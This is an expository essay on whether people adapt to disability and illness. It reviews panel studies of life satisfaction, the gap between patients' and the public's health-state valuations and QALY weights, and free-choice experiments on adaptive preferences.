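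Partial recovery could still reflect a change in how people use the rating scale. Oswald and Powdthavee think this unlikely, because people who had changed their standards would have reported no loss, yet some loss remained even after years of disability. This reasoning rules out a complete change of standards but not a partial one. Scores for psychiatric distress in the same survey are better evidence, since they also improved after the first shock. However, people answer that questionnaire by comparing themselves with their usual state, which may also have changed.

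*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* reports that after people developed a lasting illness or disability, their life satisfaction recovered more than their ratings of their own health did. *Can time heal all wounds* likewise reports that health ratings did not keep up with the damage to people's health. Many disabled people therefore seem to know that their health is poor and to be fairly satisfied with their lives anyway, unlike the women near Mahabubnagar, who did not know that they were malnourished.

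### Mood through the day

These panel studies mostly measured life satisfaction, not daily mood. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured momentary mood in people with kidney failure who depended on a machine to clean their blood, usually for several hours at a time, several times a week. They compared these patients with healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. Everyone recorded their mood on a handheld computer at intervals for a week.

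Riis and colleagues found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people. They concluded that the patients had largely, if not completely, adapted, and that healthy people who tried to predict the patients' mood had not foreseen this. The patients did not seem to have an unrealistic view of themselves either. Before the sampling began, they estimated their mood in a typical week 0.11 points higher than the healthy people estimated theirs, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. Their sampled mood was slightly lower than the healthy people's, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

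The study was too small to rule out a difference. The database lists 49 respondents. If that is the total, the margin of error for a difference between two equal groups is about 0.56 standard deviations either way. If there were 49 in each group, it is about 0.4. The study could therefore have missed, or nearly missed, a loss as large as the one Lucas found in life satisfaction. The database also gives non-response as 21 but does not specify people or per cent. Patients who felt miserable may have been less willing to answer a computer all week.

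Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dialysis ruins most patients' days. A chronic condition may lower people's judgments of their lives more than their mood from hour to hour, as Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues found in their review of family and work events. The European survey is evidence against this explanation for disability in general, because disabled people had lower emotional well-being in every country. However, those respondents had many different conditions, some of which affect mood directly.

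### Birth, accident, decline, pain and mental illness

For each of his thirteen conditions, Hiller looked for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, or a large single study if he found none. The table gives some of his findings on life satisfaction or quality of life. Comparisons are with people without the condition unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
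| Cerebral palsy, adults | No lower | Single study |
| Cerebral palsy, children and adolescents | Much lower | Meta-analysis |
| Spina bifida, adults | No difference | Two single studies |
| Congenital heart disease, moderate to complex | Lower | Meta-analysis |
| Spinal cord injury | Lower | Meta-analysis |
| Traumatic brain injury | Much lower | Single study |
| Huntington's disease | Considerably lower | Single study |
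| Parkinson's disease | Lower | Meta-analysis |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Lower | Meta-analysis |
| Migraine | Much lower | Single study |
| Schizophrenia | Good overall (no comparison) | Meta-analysis |

Adults disabled from birth come closest to the strong form of the paradox, in which disability makes no difference to satisfaction. In a 1992 study by Kinney and Coyle, they averaged 5.30 on a life satisfaction scale, compared with 4.97 for people who became disabled later. Someone born with cerebral palsy builds her plans around the body she has and has no earlier life to miss. Whether this counts as adaptation depends partly on the definition, since she had no drop in satisfaction to recover from. As with lifelong poverty, panel studies also have no baseline from before the condition began.

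The evidence on adults born with disabilities is thin. Nobody has pooled the studies of different congenital conditions. Children with cerebral palsy or spina bifida often report worse lives, partly because of pain and poor sleep. Surveys of adults also leave out those who died young. In one group of people born with spina bifida, half died before age 29, and the survivors who answered questions about their satisfaction had probably been less severely affected. Congenital conditions also account for a small share of disability. About 13% of Americans living outside institutions report a disability, but fewer than 1% of children under five do.

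A sudden injury leaves a person with goals she formed before her body changed. In Schulz and Decker's 1985 study, middle-aged and older people with spinal cord injuries averaged 10.8 on a life satisfaction index from 0 to 18, while a general sample averaged 13.2. Brickman's accident victims also reported being less happy than the controls. But the injury is usually a single event, so a person can learn new skills once and then rely on them.

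Multiple sclerosis, Huntington's and Parkinson's disease keep getting worse. A person who has just learnt to manage with a stick may need a wheelchair the next year and have to adapt again. In their 1999 review of hedonic adaptation, Frederick and Loewenstein found that people with progressive conditions did not fully adapt.

People feel pain whatever they compare themselves with. It is a large part of why people with rheumatoid arthritis rate their lives lower, and some conditions also disturb sleep. Hiller, who has had chronic migraines for decades, attributes most of their bad effects to the migraines themselves and some to how society treats people who have them.

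Quality of life is hard to measure in people with mental illness. Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* (2024) summarises a study that followed over 3,700 disabled people from 2011 to 2021 and found that people with psychosocial disabilities, such as mental health conditions, were at the highest risk of a consistently low quality of life. The study used the SF-6D, a health score that covers mental health as well as physical functioning, pain and vitality, so someone with depression scores lower partly because she is depressed. This does not distort the results for depression much, since low mood is bad in itself. The pooled studies of schizophrenia are harder to interpret. Hiller counts their finding of a good overall quality of life in favour of the view that disability need not lower well-being, but people with schizophrenia could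 have a good quality of life and still have a worse one than other people.

### Impairment or exclusion

*The Minority Body* (2016), by the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, is the best-known defence of the mere-difference view, which holds that being disabled makes a person's body unusual but does not by itself make her worse off. The book deals only with physical disabilities. On this view, many disabled people fare badly largely because other people discriminate against them or design buildings, jobs and schools that they cannot use. Being gay in a homophobic society can also make a person unhappy, but that does not mean there is anything wrong with being gay. The rival bad-difference view is that disability would still be bad for people even if society accommodated them fully.

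Barnes also objects to a common way of dismissing what disabled people say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers treat a disabled person's contentment as an adaptive preference, on the ground that she has settled for something worse than she could otherwise have had. Barnes replies that whether disability is worse is the question in dispute, so a critic needs independent evidence before dismissing a disabled person's testimony. This seems right, but it leaves open what the evidence is. For that, Barnes relied on two legal scholars, Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), who wrote that a "massive body of research" had found little or no permanent loss of enjoyment.

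Hiller checked the three works cited for this sentence. One argued against assisted suicide laws, one dealt only with spinal cord injury, and the third was Mehnert's survey, in which disabled people were over four times as likely to be dissatisfied. Barnes has since written that her book would have benefited from covering the research more fully, although she remains more doubtful than Hiller that the studies agree.

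In place of the bad-difference view, Hiller claims that disability affects people very differently but lowers well-being on average, even without discrimination. The best evidence against this claim comes from two studies by Emerson and colleagues. Among Australians aged 15 to 29, adjusting for background, adversity and economic and social resources reduced the gap between disabled and non-disabled people by 74% for low psychological health and by 54% for a general mental health score. In Britain, social factors accounted for 73% of the gap in personal well-being. At that rate, a 1-point gap in life ratings would shrink to 0.27 points between disabled and non-disabled people with similar incomes, jobs and social lives.

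Hiller takes the remaining 27% as some support for an effect of the impairment itself. He adds that exclusion does not account for all of the 73%, because an impairment can itself cause a social disadvantage. His migraines sometimes keep him from attending events, and no society could prevent this entirely. A person with severe fatigue might be unable to hold a full-time job even with a generous employer.

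However, his interpretation of the remaining 27% is hasty. That share covers everything the researchers did not measure, possibly including stares in the street and friends who stop calling, as well as pain. And some of the 73% may not be due to disability, since people who grow up in hardship are more likely to become disabled and would have been less satisfied anyway. The percentages therefore set neither a lower nor an upper limit on the effect of impairment.

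In the European study, low vitality was the best predictor of disabled people's lower emotional well-being, far stronger than work or social contacts. That suggests a bodily cause, but the study included people hampered by illness, so a link with low energy was almost inevitable. The gap was smaller in wealthier countries with more generous social support, which is hard to explain if impairment is the only cause. Income seems to play a minor part. In Jones and colleagues' Australian data, people's satisfaction with their income had recovered by the ninth year of disability, but their satisfaction with life had not.

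Philosophers have also asked whether such data can answer the question. Campbell and Stramondo (2017) argue that nobody can know how a disabled person's life would have gone without the disability, since she might have flourished or died in an accident. Hiller replies that nobody can know this about an individual smoker either, yet large studies were enough to establish that smoking causes cancer. His reply works for averages in the world as it is, but it is weaker for a world without discrimination, which researchers cannot observe. At best, they can compare societies that are better and worse for disabled people, such as the countries in the European study.

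Hiller and Barnes also differ over how to assess what people lose by becoming disabled. Someone whose identity rests on running loses much more from an impairment that stops her running than someone who never cared for it. Barnes can call this a transition cost, like the difficulty of moving to a country whose language one does not speak. On that account, the panel studies would measure the effect of becoming disabled rather than how bad it is to be disabled, and the good ratings given by adults with spina bifida would show what being disabled is like for people who never went through the change. Hiller answers that nearly all disabled people became disabled after forming preferences that did not adjust easily. If the transition lasts for the rest of a person's life, she is just as badly off whether or not her losses are called transition costs.

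In my view, none of this leaves much to argue about in practice.

 

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Barnes herself writes that disability "may be good for you, it may be bad for you", depending on what else is true of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the effects of most disabilities vary widely, and that the average effect is often somewhat negative in the world as it is. Some disabled people need treatment, such as pain relief for arthritis, some need changes to their surroundings, such as a ramp into the office, and many need both.

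### What remains of the paradox

Griffith University concludes that the disability paradox does "not really" hold up. In the Australian study, health-related quality of life stayed high over the decade for 33% of disabled people and stayed low for 36.5%. It started lower and improved for 19%, and started high and declined for 12%. People with less severe disabilities, higher incomes and more education did better.

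These results count less against the paradox than they seem to. SF-6D scores depend partly on what a person can physically do, so a woman who cannot climb stairs loses points even if she lives happily on the ground floor. Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees judged their own lives as a whole, and a health score cannot contradict that judgment. The paradox is that people with serious disabilities do better than outsiders expect, which can be true even if people with milder disabilities do better still.

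The claim that disabled people typically live good lives is well founded for people with slight or moderate disabilities, at least four-fifths of whom were satisfied in Mehnert's survey. It is less certain for people with severe disabilities. Hiller supports the claim partly with Powdthavee's finding that people who had been seriously disabled for four or more years averaged 4.16 on the 1 to 7 scale. That is just above the midpoint of 4, so many of them may have rated their lives below it. Among Oswald and Powdthavee's severely disabled respondents, the average was 4.05 and the standard deviation 1.78, so at least a large minority must have rated their lives below 4. These respondents were all too disabled to work, and they were worse off than disabled people in general.

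The strong form of the disability paradox holds that seriously disabled people are as satisfied with their lives as anyone else. Good evidence supports this only for some adults disabled from birth. The evidence does support a weaker form. Roughly half of people with very severe disabilities are satisfied with their lives, many people regain part of the satisfaction they lost when they became disabled, and dialysis patients seem to have much better days than healthy people imagine.

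## Why patients and the public value the same condition differently

Doctors' misjudgements of patients' quality of life can do more harm than other healthy people's, because they may affect the care doctors offer. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising US physicians. Of these, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients care of the same quality. Iezzoni, who has multiple sclerosis, told Better Care Playbook in *Physician Biases Toward People with Disability and Implications for Care Delivery* that she had expected many doctors to say quality of life was worse, but not over 80%, since the questionnaire offered "the same" as an option and people tend to choose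 answers that sound kind.

The 82.4% of doctors who answered "worse" gave a defensible answer about the average, since Hiller's review found that disabled people are on average less satisfied than others. But the question did not ask for a number, so the answers can't show how large the doctors' error was. A doctor who thinks that a serious disability takes half a point off a person's life satisfaction would give the same answer as one who thinks that it makes life hardly worth living, and only the second is clearly mistaken.

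### Putting a number on a condition

Health economists often give a health state a weight by using a time trade-off, which measures how many years of life a person would give up to be rid of it. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy*, describe how they and their colleagues used this method with people who had a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. The researchers asked patients to imagine having 10 years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months. The typical patient therefore valued 102 months in full health as much as 120 months with the bag, which gives the condition a weight of 102/120, or 0.85.

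Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. Multiplying years by weights gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so if a patient gives life with a colostomy a weight of 0.85, ten years of it come to 8.5 QALYs. The standard gamble derives the weight from risk instead of time. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of dying from a treatment that would otherwise cure her gives her condition a weight of 0.9.

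Patients usually give their condition a higher weight than the public does, but the gap varies. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, 199 patients and 221 members of the public valued the same descriptions of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. For severe disease, the average weight was 0.73 among patients and 0.65 among the public. For mild disease, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.88. Much of the gap for severe disease came from people who would not give up any length of life to avoid it, who made up 30% of patients and 10% of the public. These refusals are hard to interpret, because a patient may think the disease harms her little or may dislike the idea of trading away part of her life.

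The gap reverses for pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain gave it a lower value than people without pain did. They had predicted this because they expected healthy people to underestimate how bad conditions with no outward sign are. So outsiders can misjudge a condition in either direction, and patients do not simply put a high value on whatever condition they have.

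### What outsiders fail to imagine

One explanation is that healthy people who are asked about blindness focus on the blindness and overlook that blind people spend most of the day thinking about other things. Psychologists call this mistake a focusing illusion. Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, goes further and argues that members of the public who trade away years of life to avoid blindness are reporting how much they fear it. The public also errs by giving energy much less weight when valuing states of health than it has in people's reports about their own lives.

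If the gap arose only because outsiders think about the illness and patients don't, reminding patients of their illness should lower their ratings. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a telephone survey that tested this in people with Parkinson's disease. Callers told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated their Parkinson's, and the other half that it came from university researchers interested in life satisfaction. The first group's satisfaction with life was more closely tied to their satisfaction with their health, so the reminder worked, but on average the two groups were equally satisfied. The result also counts against the suspicion that patients exaggerate their contentment to their doctors. Still, a reminder of a familiar illness may affect ratings much less than an outsider's first vivid picture of it, so a focusing illusion could account for part of the gap.

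Healthy people may also rate a condition lower than patients do because they picture its difficult first months and overlook patients' ability to adapt, as Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) proposed in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*. To test whether this matters, Ubel, Loewenstein and their colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events in their own lives, consider whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker over time, and compare this with what they would have predicted. After the exercise, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or a leg amputated below the knee. This suggests that part of the gap comes from not thinking about adaptation, though people could also infer from the exercise what answer the researchers expected.

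The exercise led people to believe that they would be fairly happy with a disability, but it did not change what they would sacrifice to avoid one. In a later experiment, people valued paraplegia, colostomy, amputation or chronic pain using a time trade-off or a standard gamble, some after doing the exercise and some without it. The exercise made no significant difference to either measure for any of the four conditions. *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) also reported this result.

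New goals may explain why. Suppose a pianist imagines losing a hand. She may accept that her grief would fade, and even guess that she would end up enjoying teaching. But she is deciding now, when she wants to play, and by that standard a happy life as a teacher is still a loss. If so, she has not misjudged her future feelings, and telling her more about them will not change her answer. The exercise cannot show whether people reason this way, because it dealt with how strongly people feel and did not ask about their goals.

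People who have just become disabled also misjudge their future. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) followed people with new disabilities in two studies. The patients expected to improve significantly on all three aspects of well-being that the researchers asked about, but they reported little improvement. Healthy people, by contrast, underestimate how well patients live. Both errors could occur if much of the recovery happens early, so that new patients have less left to gain than they expect.

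Lacey and colleagues found that the gap is not explained by scale shift either, meaning a general habit among patients of giving higher numbers. In their test, described by Loewenstein and Ubel, people with diabetes or emphysema and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, before rating the illness. The patients did not rate these circumstances more generously than the healthy people did. They also ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the other items than the healthy people did, and scale shift would not change a ranking.

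### People who have lived with a colostomy and without one

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy, people who had had theirs reversed, and members of the public. A companion paper, *Sensitivity to disgust, stigma, and adjustment to life with a colostomy* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2007), gives details of the sample. The researchers used hospital billing records to find 330 people who had had the operation, or a similar one on the small intestine, at the University of Michigan. They sent each a questionnaire and $25 for completing it, and 195 replied. The public sample came from an internet panel. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation of colorectal cancer* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists the weights each group gave to life with a colostomy. The last row of the table converts these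 weights into months given up out of ten years.

| | Current patients | Former patients | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 95 | 100 | 567 |
| Average age | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| Average months since the operation | 50 | 31 | – |
| Operated on because of cancer | 41 | 11 | – |
| Weight given to life with a colostomy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Months given up out of 120 | 19 | 43 | 44 |

The three groups' moods were much more alike than their trade-offs. Kahneman reported little if any difference in how they felt at the time of the survey. He said he found this almost impossible to believe, and took his disbelief as an illustration of the error. The current patients also remembered being much happier before the operation than the healthy group was, so they seem to have exaggerated what they had lost.

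Many patients can be miserable even when the average patient is content. Among the patients, those who were more easily disgusted by smells and bowel movements were less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.34), apparently because they felt more stigmatised. A very squeamish person who fears a colostomy may therefore be predicting her own future more accurately than the average patient's mood suggests.

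Former patients gave life with a colostomy almost the same weight as the public did, which is a problem for the view that patients should have the last word because they know what the condition is like. John Stuart Mill argued that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. By that test, former patients are better qualified than current patients, who must remember life without a colostomy, and far better qualified than the public, who must imagine life with one. Either the public was right about colostomies, or people who recover forget what living with one was like.

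Smith and his co-authors favour the second answer, suggesting that former patients inferred how they had felt from their beliefs about how a colostomy must have affected them, rather than recalling it. Other research gives reason to distrust such memories. Kahneman describes two patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. One was in pain for 22 minutes and the other for 8, but the second remembered the examination as worse because it had ended when the pain was severe. Across many such patients, the average of the pain at its worst and at the end predicted the remembered pain well, and the length of the examination hardly mattered.

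The same rule can affect choices. In another experiment, volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial involved more pain in total, yet Kahneman reports that people will choose more pain when it has a better ending. If former patients remember a colostomy in this way, a bag that leaked at a wedding may affect their judgment of the condition more than a hundred uneventful weeks.

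Kahneman interprets the colostomy study differently. He and Tversky argued that people judge their health, like their wealth, against a reference point, usually their present situation. A healthy person therefore sees a colostomy as a loss, while a patient sees its reversal as a gain, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size. The former patients are now healthy, so they share the public's reference point, which would explain why their weights agree even if the former patients have forgotten nothing. *It must be awful for them* also argues that the gap between patients and the public may reflect differences of perspective, with neither group simply over- or undervaluing the condition.

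The former patients may also have remembered accurately. Nobody measured their moods while they had the bag, and the cheerfulness of current patients is only indirect evidence of how they felt. Many of them may have had a colostomy for only a few months, while they were still ill, which would have given them little time to adapt. They also had different illnesses, and far fewer of them had cancer. Someone who recovered from cancer with a permanent colostomy may accept the bag as necessary for staying alive more readily than someone for whom it was a temporary nuisance. The public sample is weaker still, since only 8.4% of the people invited began the survey. A study that followed the same patients before, during and after a colostomy would show how much of the difference is due to memory.

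### As happy as anyone, and still wanting a cure

The current patients would give up about 15% of their remaining lives to be rid of a condition that seemed to have little effect on their mood. A 1976 study that Loewenstein and Ubel cite found that many dialysis patients would give up over half of their remaining lives for working kidneys. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about more than how they feel. Kidney failure limits where a person can travel and what work she can do, and she may want those options back even if her days are pleasant without them. This agrees with Sen's view that well-being depends partly on what people are able to do.

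In one study of dying, volunteers compared two patients who both spent their last 30 days in intensive care, one with worse care than the other. They shortened the better-treated patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good overall. The median volunteer took off more than seven months of healthy life in exchange for one month's improvement in a single respect, such as pain or support for the family. If people valued a life by adding up how each day felt, it is hard to see how one better month could be worth seven healthy ones.

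However, the colostomy patients overestimated how happy they used to be, so some may have been willing to give up months of life for happiness that a cure would not bring. Answers to questions about such trades may also be unreliable. Kahneman doubts that people have stable preferences about states of health for a survey to discover, and compares trying to measure them to trying to measure the ether, a substance physicists once wrongly believed in.

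*Thinking about it*, which used 1,173 US surveys, found that people's time trade-offs were related to how often and how intensely they had negative thoughts about their health. People who would give up the most years of life for better health may feel worse than the averages suggest, although their negative thoughts may also come from wanting a cure. The adaptation exercise seems to be the best evidence for Loewenstein and Ubel's interpretation, because it corrected people's expectations about happiness without changing their trade-offs. But the participants were healthy people imagining a disability, and patients might have responded differently.

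Whatever the reason, a patient's contentment is poor evidence that she would decline treatment. A clinic that stopped offering colostomy reversals because its patients were content would deny them an operation that most of them would give up a year or more of life to have.

### What the gap does to a health budget

The median patient would give up 1 year of life in 10 to avoid severe Crohn's disease, a weight of 0.9, and the median member of the public would give up 3 in 10, a weight of 0.7. Suppose a patient has 20 years to live. A cure that does not lengthen her life raises each year's weight to 1, so it is worth 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 QALYs on the patients' weight and 20 × (1 − 0.7) = 6 on the public's. Saving her life without curing her is worth 20 × 0.9 = 18 QALYs on the patients' weight and 20 × 0.7 = 14 on the public's. The table also includes the colostomy weights and leaves out the discount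 that agencies usually apply to future years.

| Whose weight | Weight | QALYs from a cure | QALYs from saving an uncured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's patients, severe disease | 0.90 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Public, severe Crohn's disease | 0.70 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Current colostomy patients | 0.84 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Former colostomy patients | 0.64 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Public, colostomy | 0.63 | 7.4 | 12.6 |

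The two columns always add up to 20, so any weight that raises the value of a cure lowers the value of saving an uncured patient's life. Suppose a health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY. With the Crohn's weights, a £60,000 cure costs £10,000 per QALY using the public's weight and £30,000 using the patients', so the service would fund it only if it used the public's weight. A £300,000 treatment that saves an uncured patient's life costs about £21,400 per QALY using the public's weight and £16,700 using the patients', so the service would fund it only if it used the patients' weight.

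Weights based on mood would give an even more extreme result. If colostomy patients feel as well as everyone else, their weight is 1, so a cure is worth nothing and saving their lives counts as much as saving anyone's. Loewenstein and Ubel object that a service using such weights might not spend money on preventing amputations and spinal injuries. A service could try to value both cures and lifesaving highly by using the public's weight for cures and the patients' weight for saving lives. But a treatment that both saved and cured a patient with severe Crohn's disease would be worth 18 QALYs for saving her life plus 6 for the cure. That total of 24 is more than the 20 a healthy person gets from the same 20 years.

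*The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, by Menzel and his co-authors, distinguishes kinds of adaptation that support patients' ratings from kinds that undermine them. This distinction is hard for a health service to apply, because no one can tell from a single weight which kinds of adaptation produced it. Stolk and van Nooten wanted the weights to reflect the effort of adapting as well as its result.

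Jeong and Cairns note that economists generally consider the public's preferences appropriate where taxpayers pay for most health care. Taxpayers are also future patients who do not yet know what they will need, much like people choosing an insurance policy. This argument for the public's weights does not depend on who understands illness better. Loewenstein and Ubel reply that the weights will be flawed if they rest on wrong predictions about life with an illness. The objection is fair, but in their own exercise, people who had thought about adaptation gave the same weights as people who had not, so the predictions it corrected do not seem to determine the public's weights. Patients' weights also do not always make cures look less valuable. People in pain rate pain as worse than the public does, so using their weights would increase the value of pain relief.

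Many evaluations draw on both groups. Patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire, and researchers convert the answers into a weight using values that members of the public gave in time trade-offs or standard gambles. Jeong and Cairns reviewed 57 studies of colorectal cancer and found that 32 took this approach. They also report that some agencies prefer it when deciding whether to recommend a new treatment. Kahneman said in 2007 that in Britain, as in most other places, the preferences that counted were the public's.

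The most common questionnaire in the review was the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A patient who has come to terms with being unable to walk still reports that she can't walk, so her contentment affects her EQ-5D weight only if it makes her less anxious or depressed. The EQ-5D has no question about energy, which matters a lot in people's own reports, or about managing the bag worn over an opening in the abdomen. In one study in the review, people with such an opening had an EQ-5D weight of 0.836 and people without one 0.870. If that difference were due entirely to the bag, removing it would be worth about 0.7 QALYs over 20 years, much less than the 3.2 implied by current patients' trade-offs or the 7.4 implied by the public's.

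## Wanting less because more is out of reach

The colostomy patients had adapted emotionally and seemed about as cheerful as healthy people, but most would still have given up months of life to be rid of the bag. Elster's fox, by contrast, stops wanting the grapes because he cannot reach them. To show that people do the same, researchers need evidence that a preference changed and that limited options caused the change.

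Suppose a woman in a village with no secondary school says she does not want to study any further. If she once wanted to, but came to think of schooling as pointless after her parents ruled it out, her preference is adaptive. But she may have spent a term at a school in town and hated it. Her preference would then come from what she learnt about school, and she would feel the same if there were one next door. Or she may like the work she is used to, as do many people who had every chance to leave theirs. It is hard to tell habit from adaptation if she never tried anything else because nothing else was open to her.

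She may also still want to study. If she is resigned, she has given up hope and no longer makes plans. If she is silent, she may have plans but not mention them because her father-in-law is listening to the interview. Private questions and new opportunities should reveal some of these differences.

| What lies behind "I don't want to study" | What she would say in private | If a free school opened nearby |
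|---|---|---|
| Limits changed her preference | The same | She might come to want it, perhaps slowly |
| She tried school and disliked it | The same | She would stay away |
| She is used to her work | The same | She would probably stay away at first |
| Resignation | She would have liked to | She would enrol once she believed in the offer |
| Silence | She wants to | She would enrol if her family could not punish her for it |

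Experimenters have mostly studied changes in preference, because they can produce small ones in an afternoon. Evidence about people's silence comes mainly from researchers who have lived among them.

### The free-choice experiments

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household products such as toasters, let each of them choose one of two products to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. They now rated the product they had chosen higher and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. A woman who has turned down a good toaster can ease the discomfort by deciding that it was worse than she first thought.

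Researchers repeated the experiment for half a century with much the same result. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this result could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. In a common version, participants rank 15 items, choose between the items they ranked 7th and 9th, and rank all 15 again. The spread is the number of places the chosen item has risen plus the number the rejected item has fallen. A positive average spread is supposed to show that choosing changed what people wanted.

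Suppose 100 people rank item A 7th and item B 9th. For 75 of them the ranking is accurate. The other 25 were careless and swapped the two items by mistake. Everyone then chooses the item they prefer and ranks the items again, this time carefully. The 75 choose A and their rankings stay the same, so their spread is 0. The 25 choose B, which rises two places while A falls two, so their spread is 4. The average spread is 1, although nobody's preferences changed.

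A control group does not solve the problem as experimenters had hoped. Typically the controls ranked the items twice without choosing, and the experimenters compared them with the participants who chose the item they had ranked higher, on average about 75% of those who made a choice. In the example, those 75 people have a spread of 0. The control group also includes the careless people, for whom A falls two places and B rises two, so its average spread is −1. The choosers again seem to have shifted by one place, but only because the experimenter removed the careless people from one group and not the other.

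Chen and Risen offered a general proof that the spread will be positive, even with perfectly stable preferences, if rankings and choices both partly reflect what people want and rankings do so imperfectly. According to Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, the theorem is mathematically wrong except in a particular case. Counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose the first ranking exaggerates how far apart the items are, so that 90 of the 100 people really prefer A by one place instead of two, and 10 prefer B by one place. The 90 now have a spread of −1 and the 10 have a spread of 3, for an average of −0.6.

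So the error isn't inevitable, but Chen and Risen's experiments suggest that it is common. They changed the order of the task so that participants ranked the items twice before choosing between two of them. The second ranking still shifted in favor of the item they later chose, so the choice could not have caused the change.

This order of tasks has become a standard correction. Researchers measure the spread among people who choose last, subtract it from the spread among people who choose between the two rankings, and count only the difference as an effect of choosing. Another correction is a blind choice, in which a participant picks one of two hidden items and finds out afterwards what she picked, so her choice can't reveal a preference she already had.

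Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that had corrected the problem, with 2,191 participants in all. They found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). The studies averaged about 50 participants, and published small studies often overstate effects because those with weak results go unpublished. Enisman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none.

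Not every experiment has found the effect. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* asked participants to compare the items directly and found no change in preference after a choice. *Does choice change preferences?*, a large online experiment with real payments, effectively randomised the first choice and found no support for the effect among monetary lotteries. The effect may be real for toasters and holidays but absent for lotteries, because a lottery consists of a few probabilities and sums of money and leaves less room for reinterpretation.

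The change in preferences can last for years. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which participants rated holiday destinations, chose between pairs of similar ones, and rated the destinations again straight away and three years later. They still preferred the destinations they had chosen, but only when they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had told them which one to pick.

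That restriction limits what the free-choice experiments can show about poverty. The woman in the village was never offered a secondary school, so she did not turn one down. If preferences shift only to justify a person's own decisions, deprived people should show less of this kind of adaptation than people with plenty to choose from. Some brain-imaging evidence also indicates that ratings shift while people are deciding, not afterwards. A hard decision makes people look closely at how the options differ, so part of the shift may be learning.

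### When nobody asked them

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, came closer to the fox's situation by varying whether people could change their minds. Students on a photography course printed two of their favourite pictures and had to give one up. Some had to decide for good, while others had a few days in which they could swap. The students who could swap ended up liking their picture less than those who could not. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, did not expect the chance to swap to make a difference.

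Chen and Risen's objection has little force here because the experimenters decided at random which students could swap, rather than sorting them by what they had chosen. The result suggests that losing an option can itself make people more content with what they have, which is close to what Elster feared. But the students were choosing between two pictures they already liked, which is very different from choosing between two bad jobs.

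People also adjust to outcomes they did not choose. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Both Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party did not show this effect. Students' opinions of possible changes to tuition fees followed a similar pattern, again only when the outcome mattered to them.

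Kristin Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same thing outside the laboratory. She surveyed people in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably once it was in force. Ontarians found ways to justify a new smoking ban, and Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency after his inauguration. People already knew these changes were coming, so the news cannot explain the shifts, and a few days gave them little time to learn how the bottle ban worked in practice.

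People sometimes resist a restriction instead of accepting it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told participants that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Participants who also read that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits were more favourable to the idea than those who read nothing about a new law. Participants who read that the law would probably pass, but might not, were less favourable than those who read nothing about it. Psychologists call this angry response to a threatened freedom reactance.

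If the same is true of more serious restrictions, a small chance of escape may make people less content than no chance at all. That would help explain why discontent rose among the women near Mahabubnagar after a government programme told them that their conditions could improve. It would also mean that contentment is least informative about people's conditions when they have no chance of escape.

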